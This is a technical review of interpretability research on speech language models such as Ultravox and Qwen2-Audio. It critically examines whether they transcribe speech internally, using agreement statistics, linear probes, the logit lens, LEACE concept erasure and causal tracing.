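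Interventions on models without this extra training give better support for Billa's view. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) identified the parts of Ultravox that mattered most for answering from text and ablated them. The share of answers that followed the recording rose from 18–37%, depending on the type of conflict, to 81–95%. This suggests that the information from the recording was already available. The evidence is convincing only if the replacement activations were neutral, because activations taken from the opposite sentence would have supplied the recording's answer by themselves.

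Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, tested Qwen2-Audio on written claims that contradicted the voice, such as a claim that a female speaker was male. A probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the adapter's output, so neither the encoder nor the adapter had lost it. Yet the model nearly always accepted the claim. When they stopped the words of the model's answer from attending to the claim in layers 10 to 21, the share of free-form answers that followed the claim fell from 100% to 38%. So the conflict over the speaker's gender in Qwen2-Audio is decided inside the language model. However, the improvement appeared only when the model answered in its own words, whereas Billa's questions were all multiple-choice.

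## Do speech language models transcribe speech internally?

A speech language model receives the whole recording, so it could use the speaker's tone and pauses as well as the words. It could also work out the words and leave the rest unused, which would make it a cascade with a hidden transcript. Billa (2026) argues in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* that current speech language models mostly come close to this.

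The hypothesis concerns tasks for which the words are enough. Let A be the recording, T its transcript and Y the right answer, and let I(A; Y) be the amount of information that the recording gives about the answer. The acoustic surplus is

**ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)**

A task is *text-sufficient* if this surplus is close to zero. "What is the capital of Austria?" is text-sufficient, but "Do I sound tired?" isn't, because the answer depends on the voice. Billa predicts that on text-sufficient tasks, a speech language model and a cascade with the same language model will give the same answer to each question, even when that answer is wrong.

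Billa says that this must happen in any model that recovers the transcript, but it doesn't follow from the definition, since two people can read the same transcript and answer differently. Text sufficiency measures how well an ideal listener could do with the words alone, not how a particular network uses them, so the prediction needs testing.

### Agreement question by question

If a speech model containing Llama and a cascade containing Qwen disagree about the capital of Australia, the reason might be how they process sound, or it might be that one language model is more accurate about capitals. Billa therefore built each cascade from the recogniser Whisper and the same language model that the speech model contains. On commonsense questions, this raised Ultravox's agreement with the cascade from 0.65 to 0.78.

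These figures are values of Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

With four equally common labels, chance agreement is 25%, so two systems that agree on 95% of items have a κ of 0.93. Ultravox and its matched cascade reached 0.93 when sorting news items into four topics, and 0.75 when judging whether a text was positive or negative. Two cascades with the same language model but recognisers of different quality reached 0.93 to 0.98, about as high as one could expect. Qwen2-Audio and its cascade agreed less, at 0.54 to 0.85.

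Two systems can have a fairly high κ just because both are good at the task. If each sorted 83% of news items correctly, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, κ would be about 0.60. Their errors are more informative than κ. When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news item wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong label at random. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcript was correct, so the mistake came after recognition. For example, both systems filed a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft under business instead of science and technology.

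Many people would make that mistake too, so some of the 96% must come from the news items. Phi-4-Multimodal and its cascade also chose the same wrong label 94% of the time, although their overall κ was only 0.85. Billa reports that pairs with the same language model share more wrong answers than pairs with different ones, which is better evidence that the language model causes the shared errors.

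Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that Ultravox transcribes speech internally, because any representation that gave Llama the same meaning could lead to the same mistakes. The agreement also comes from clean recordings of synthetic voices. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, a Whisper cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the text-sufficient tasks, while the speech language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions.

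### The language model inside Qwen2-Audio

Billa concludes from the lower agreement that Qwen2-Audio processes speech differently from a cascade. That inference requires the cascade to use the same language model that Qwen2-Audio was built on, and it probably doesn't. The cascade uses Qwen2-7B, but Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* that they built Qwen2-Audio on the older Qwen-7B.

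The number of layers supports the view that Qwen2-Audio is built on Qwen-7B rather than Qwen2-7B. Billa reports measurements from layer 31 of Qwen2-Audio, but Qwen2-7B has only 28 layers, according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 33 layers for Qwen-7B, apparently counting the input vectors as a layer. Excluding the input vectors leaves 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

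Chu and colleagues also describe the weights of both the encoder and the language model as trainable, so even the original Qwen-7B would be an imperfect match. Qwen2-Audio may still handle sound differently from a cascade, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of using different language models.

### Finding words in the layers

To look for a transcript inside the models, Billa used two methods. A linear probe computes

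**scores = Wh + b**

from an internal state h, with one score for each possible label, and training adjusts only W and b. Billa's main text probe assigned a character or a blank to each vector, merged repeats, and compared the result with the true transcript.

The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends by multiplying its final state by a matrix U that gives every token a score. As *AudioLens* (2025) explains, the logit lens applies the same step to states from earlier layers:

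**token probabilities = softmax(U × norm(h))**

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues compared adapter outputs with the model's input token embeddings, whereas the logit lens uses its unembedding matrix. Billa measured the share of the highest-scoring tokens that occurred anywhere in the true transcript.

| Layer | Ultravox, characters from probe | Qwen2-Audio, characters from probe | Ultravox, tokens from lens | Qwen2-Audio, tokens from lens |
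|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 31 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

In Qwen2-Audio, the probe recovers about half of the characters in the first layers and fewer in the last. In Ultravox, it recovers almost none in the first layers and a fifth by the last. Billa infers that Qwen2-Audio transcribes speech in its encoder, while Ultravox does so across the layers of its language model.

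The paper attributes this contrast to a "cross-attention" connection in Qwen2-Audio, through which the language model would access the encoder's output separately. Chu and colleagues describe no such connection. They say that a pooling layer halves the number of vectors from the encoder, and the language model predicts text from the result. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, also say that the encoder's output goes in front of the language model's other input, and Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, calls the adapter linear. Both models seem to receive speech in the same general way, so the contrast needs another explanation.

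One possible cause is the probe, which can produce at most one character per vector. Fluent English has roughly 14 characters a second, counting spaces. An adapter that passed on 6.25 vectors a second, like the one in the FBK system, would limit the probe to about 45% of the characters, whatever the vectors contained. Qwen2-Audio's 25 vectors a second are more than enough. If Ultravox's adapter shortens speech more than Qwen2-Audio's does, that alone will lower its scores.

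Whisper's results also show that the probe can score low even when the words are present. The probe recovered only 26% of the characters from the last layer of Whisper's encoder, yet Whisper's decoder writes good transcripts from that same output. Ultravox's 3% at layer 0 therefore doesn't show that the words are missing there.

The logit-lens scores need a baseline, because "the" and "of" occur in most transcripts. For a recording that mentions the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". "July" could be a failed transcription or Llama's prediction of how such a sentence continues, since its last layer normally predicts the next word.

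*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) used a better control, comparing the spoken words with other words of similar frequency that had just as many chances to appear. The models learned from sequences that switch between text and speech units mid-sentence, without being trained to transcribe. A spoken word counted as found if it was among the ten best candidates at any layer while the speaker was saying it. In the main model, the logit lens found 62% of spoken words and a linear probe found 88%. The control words scored much lower.

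The text appeared mostly in the middle layers, before the model returned to predicting speech. It sometimes grew as the spoken word continued, from "king" to "kingdom". For the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" also appeared, though nobody had said it. The lens detected only 4% of words when the same Llama model was trained on speech and text separately, compared with 49% when a third of its training used mixed sequences. Internal text therefore depends on training, not just on starting from a text model.

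### Giving the hidden text to another model

Billa next tested whether the text in Ultravox's last layer is enough to produce its answers. The experiment decoded that text with the logit lens and gave it to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, along with the usual question. The last two columns show the share of correct answers:

| Task | κ with Ultravox, decoded text | κ with Ultravox, Whisper transcript | Accuracy, decoded text | Accuracy, Ultravox |
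|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.943 | 0.933 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 0.141 | 0.737 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense | 0.253 | 0.800 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion | 0.154 | 0.556 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a news topic. On sentiment, the decoded text gives accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Ultravox itself gets 84% right, so it must be using information that the decoded text lacks, such as a "not" that the lens failed to recover.

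The news result shows that the decoded text is sufficient for another copy of Llama, but not that Ultravox uses it. In a transformer, later positions get information from an audio position through attention, which works on the states entering each layer. The state leaving the last layer at that position is used only to predict the next token, and the system discards that prediction. If the lens read this state, the decoded text had no influence on the answer. If the lens read the state entering the last layer, only that layer could have used the text. The text is at most a trace of what earlier layers passed on.

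A decoder can also produce fluent text that doesn't come from the audio. Glazer and colleagues skipped the upper layers of the speech encoder and passed an earlier layer's output to the decoder. Whisper then transcribed a sentence beginning "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Qwen2-Audio produced "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, in three languages. The logit lens has less scope for this error because it decodes each state separately, but those states may still include words that Llama predicted rather than took from the audio.

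### How linear concept erasure works

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for erasing a concept from a model's states so that no linear classifier can detect the concept, while changing the states as little as possible.

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of activations, so its average score for a class depends only on the class's average activations. If recordings about Austria and about Australia have the same average activations, no choice of weights can give them different average scores. Belrose and colleagues prove that equal class averages are necessary and sufficient to stop every linear classifier from beating one that ignores its input, as measured by any convex loss. The class averages are equal exactly when every activation has zero covariance with the labels.

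For two classes, their formula reduces to

**new x = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]**

where d is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction measures how far x leans towards one class, after allowing for correlations between activations, and the formula subtracts that much of d.

Suppose two neurons in the phone have these activations:

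**neuron 1 = country + loudness and neuron 2 = loudness**

The country is 1 for Austria and −1 for Australia, and loudness varies around zero independently of the country. The average activations for the two countries differ only in neuron 1. Setting neuron 1 to its overall average would remove both the country and the loudness from that neuron. LEACE uses neuron 2 to work out how much of neuron 1 is loudness, then subtracts only the country, leaving the loudness in both neurons.

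The gentler method matters in practice. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. Because both methods removed the target concept and did far more harm than the random control, comparing them with that control couldn't show how much of the older method's harm was collateral damage.

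### What the erasure broke

Billa applied LEACE at nine layers of each model, using several kinds of label. In the main "text" condition, the label was the first word of each recording, which stood in for text in general.

| Information erased | Directions removed | Ultravox, news | Ultravox, sentiment | Qwen2-Audio, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9% | 86.1% | 80.6% |
| First word ("text") | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
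| Characters in order | 49 | 9.0% | 63.8% | 0.0% |
| Character frequencies | 48 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9% | 84.6% | 74.0% |
| *Expected from guessing* | | *25%* | *50%* | *25%* |

Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary for the models' answers. The contrast between 0.0% and 78.9% is less decisive than it looks, because 0.0% is far below chance. If Ultravox had lost the words but could still answer, it would have guessed a label and been right about a quarter of the time, so it would almost never have scored zero over 1,000 news items. Ultravox must have stopped giving usable answers.

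Ultravox might have replied that it couldn't hear anything, which would fit Billa's account, or it might have produced gibberish. Gibberish is a serious possibility because the erasure stayed on while the model generated text, so it altered the states from which Ultravox had to write the word "sports" as well as those that came from the recording. A language model with damaged word representations can't write an answer, however it processes speech.

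The collapse is also surprising because the first word of a news item rarely determines its topic, so removing only that word's identity should do little harm. The eraser must have removed much more, perhaps directions that separate words in general.

Billa also turned off the part of LEACE that restores the average, μ. If Q is the matrix that picks out the unwanted component, LEACE normally computes x − Q(x − μ), but the experiment computed x − Qx. Like zero ablation, this removes a constant that later layers may depend on. Billa made the change because the average came from audio positions and didn't suit the text that the model was generating, and restoring it made the model collapse. The collapse shows how easily an intervention during generation can break these models.

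Random erasure is a weak control here because it matches only the number of directions erased, not the variance they contain. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 159 random directions contain about 4% of the variance on average. Selected directions can contain far more. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, 11 selected directions in the output of Ultravox's adapter held 63.6% of the variance, while 11 random ones held 2.8%.

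Matching the variance wouldn't be enough either, since removing those 11 selected directions slightly improved the model's loss. The number of directions removed is also a poor measure of how much the removal disturbs the model. In the erasure experiment, removing two directions for pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's news and sentiment scores more than removing 159 random ones.

The erasers also overlapped in what they removed. In Qwen2-Audio, removing pitch and loudness lowered the text probe's score by up to 0.25, so that condition damaged text as well as sound. In Ultravox, the same removal barely lowered the score, but the score was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

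The most informative control would be to apply the same erasers to typed versions of the news items. Typed text needs no internal transcription, so if accuracy still fell to zero, the erasure must have broken Ultravox's handling of words in general. Restricting the erasure to audio positions would leave the instructions and the answer unaffected. If only the probabilities of the four labels were scored, a model without any information would get about 25%, which would make the effect of losing the words easier to recognise.

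Fitting LEACE to shuffled first-word labels would make a better comparison than random directions, because the same procedure would choose the same number of directions from the same recordings. Another option is SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes. It erases a concept but preserves the covariance between the states and the task's own labels, which here are the news topics. If accuracy still fell to zero with SPLINCE, the cause couldn't be the loss of linearly readable topic information.

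### Interventions on other speech models

Glazer and colleagues intervened in Whisper and Qwen2-Audio to see how the models resolve conflicts between the sound of a word and what the context makes likely. They made 700 recordings with an unlikely word that sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper transcribed the likely word in 153 cases. They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on white noise. Replacing outputs in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and replacing outputs in the decoder did so in 126.

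They conclude that the encoder represents expectations about meaning in addition to describing sound. If that is right, even a cascade doesn't divide neatly into one part that processes sound and another that processes meaning. But they tried patching many components, and the two counts overlap, so a case seems to have counted as restored if any patch worked. When a model assigns "lice" and "rice" nearly equal probability, many kinds of disturbance could change its output. Applying the same patches to recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly would show how often the patches introduce errors.

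Their other intervention targeted repetition, since Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. They collected 102 recordings likely to cause this. Patching the decoder's cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and patching a single head in layer 18 stopped it in 78%. The same interventions on self-attention and feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that the repetition depends on how the decoder uses the audio, though a full test would also check whether the rest of each transcript stayed correct.

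In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) studied information that a transcript mostly leaves out: the speaker's emotion and gender, the language spoken, and the animal making a sound. They used causal tracing, replacing the audio with silence and then restoring the original states at the written words of the prompt, one layer at a time. They measured recovery, the share of the right answer's lost probability that each restoration brought back. In the two Qwen audio models, recovery stayed near zero until about layer 18 and then rose sharply. It rose much earlier in Voxtral, and gradually in two DeSTA models.

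These results count against the idea that speech language models pass on *only* a transcript, because the analysis covers questions that the models answered correctly when given the recording but not when given silence. The experiment restored states only at written words, so it shows when information reaches those words. The audio positions could already have been processing the speech in the early layers. The results therefore don't show that the early layers of the Qwen models ignore sound, which Chen and colleagues suggest by proposing to treat those layers as text processors.

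The researchers also found that the last word of the prompt had the largest effect, and they call it a bottleneck. Some of this effect follows from the model's design. The model computes its answer from the final state at that position, so restoring that state must restore the answer.

Silence may not be a neutral substitute either, since Glazer and colleagues point out that recognisers sometimes produce fluent sentences for recordings without speech. For gender, a better substitute would be another speaker saying the same words.

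Billa's own follow-up supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, that these models keep the sound of the voice but make little use of it. Ultravox named the speaker's emotion correctly in 17.3% of recordings, about the same as guessing among six emotions. After emotion training that updated only the language model, it got 61.8% right, so the unchanged encoder and adapter must already have been passing on information about emotion. The same training would not produce such a gain in a cascade unless the words themselves revealed the emotion.

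None of these experiments directly tests whether Ultravox treats a spoken word as text. A direct test would take the states that Llama forms when someone types "Australia" and insert them where a speaker says "Austria". If the model then named Canberra as the capital, and also gave Australia's currency and language when asked, its later layers would be using spoken and typed words in the same way. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a spoken word covers a different number of positions from a typed one and the inserted states might not fit.
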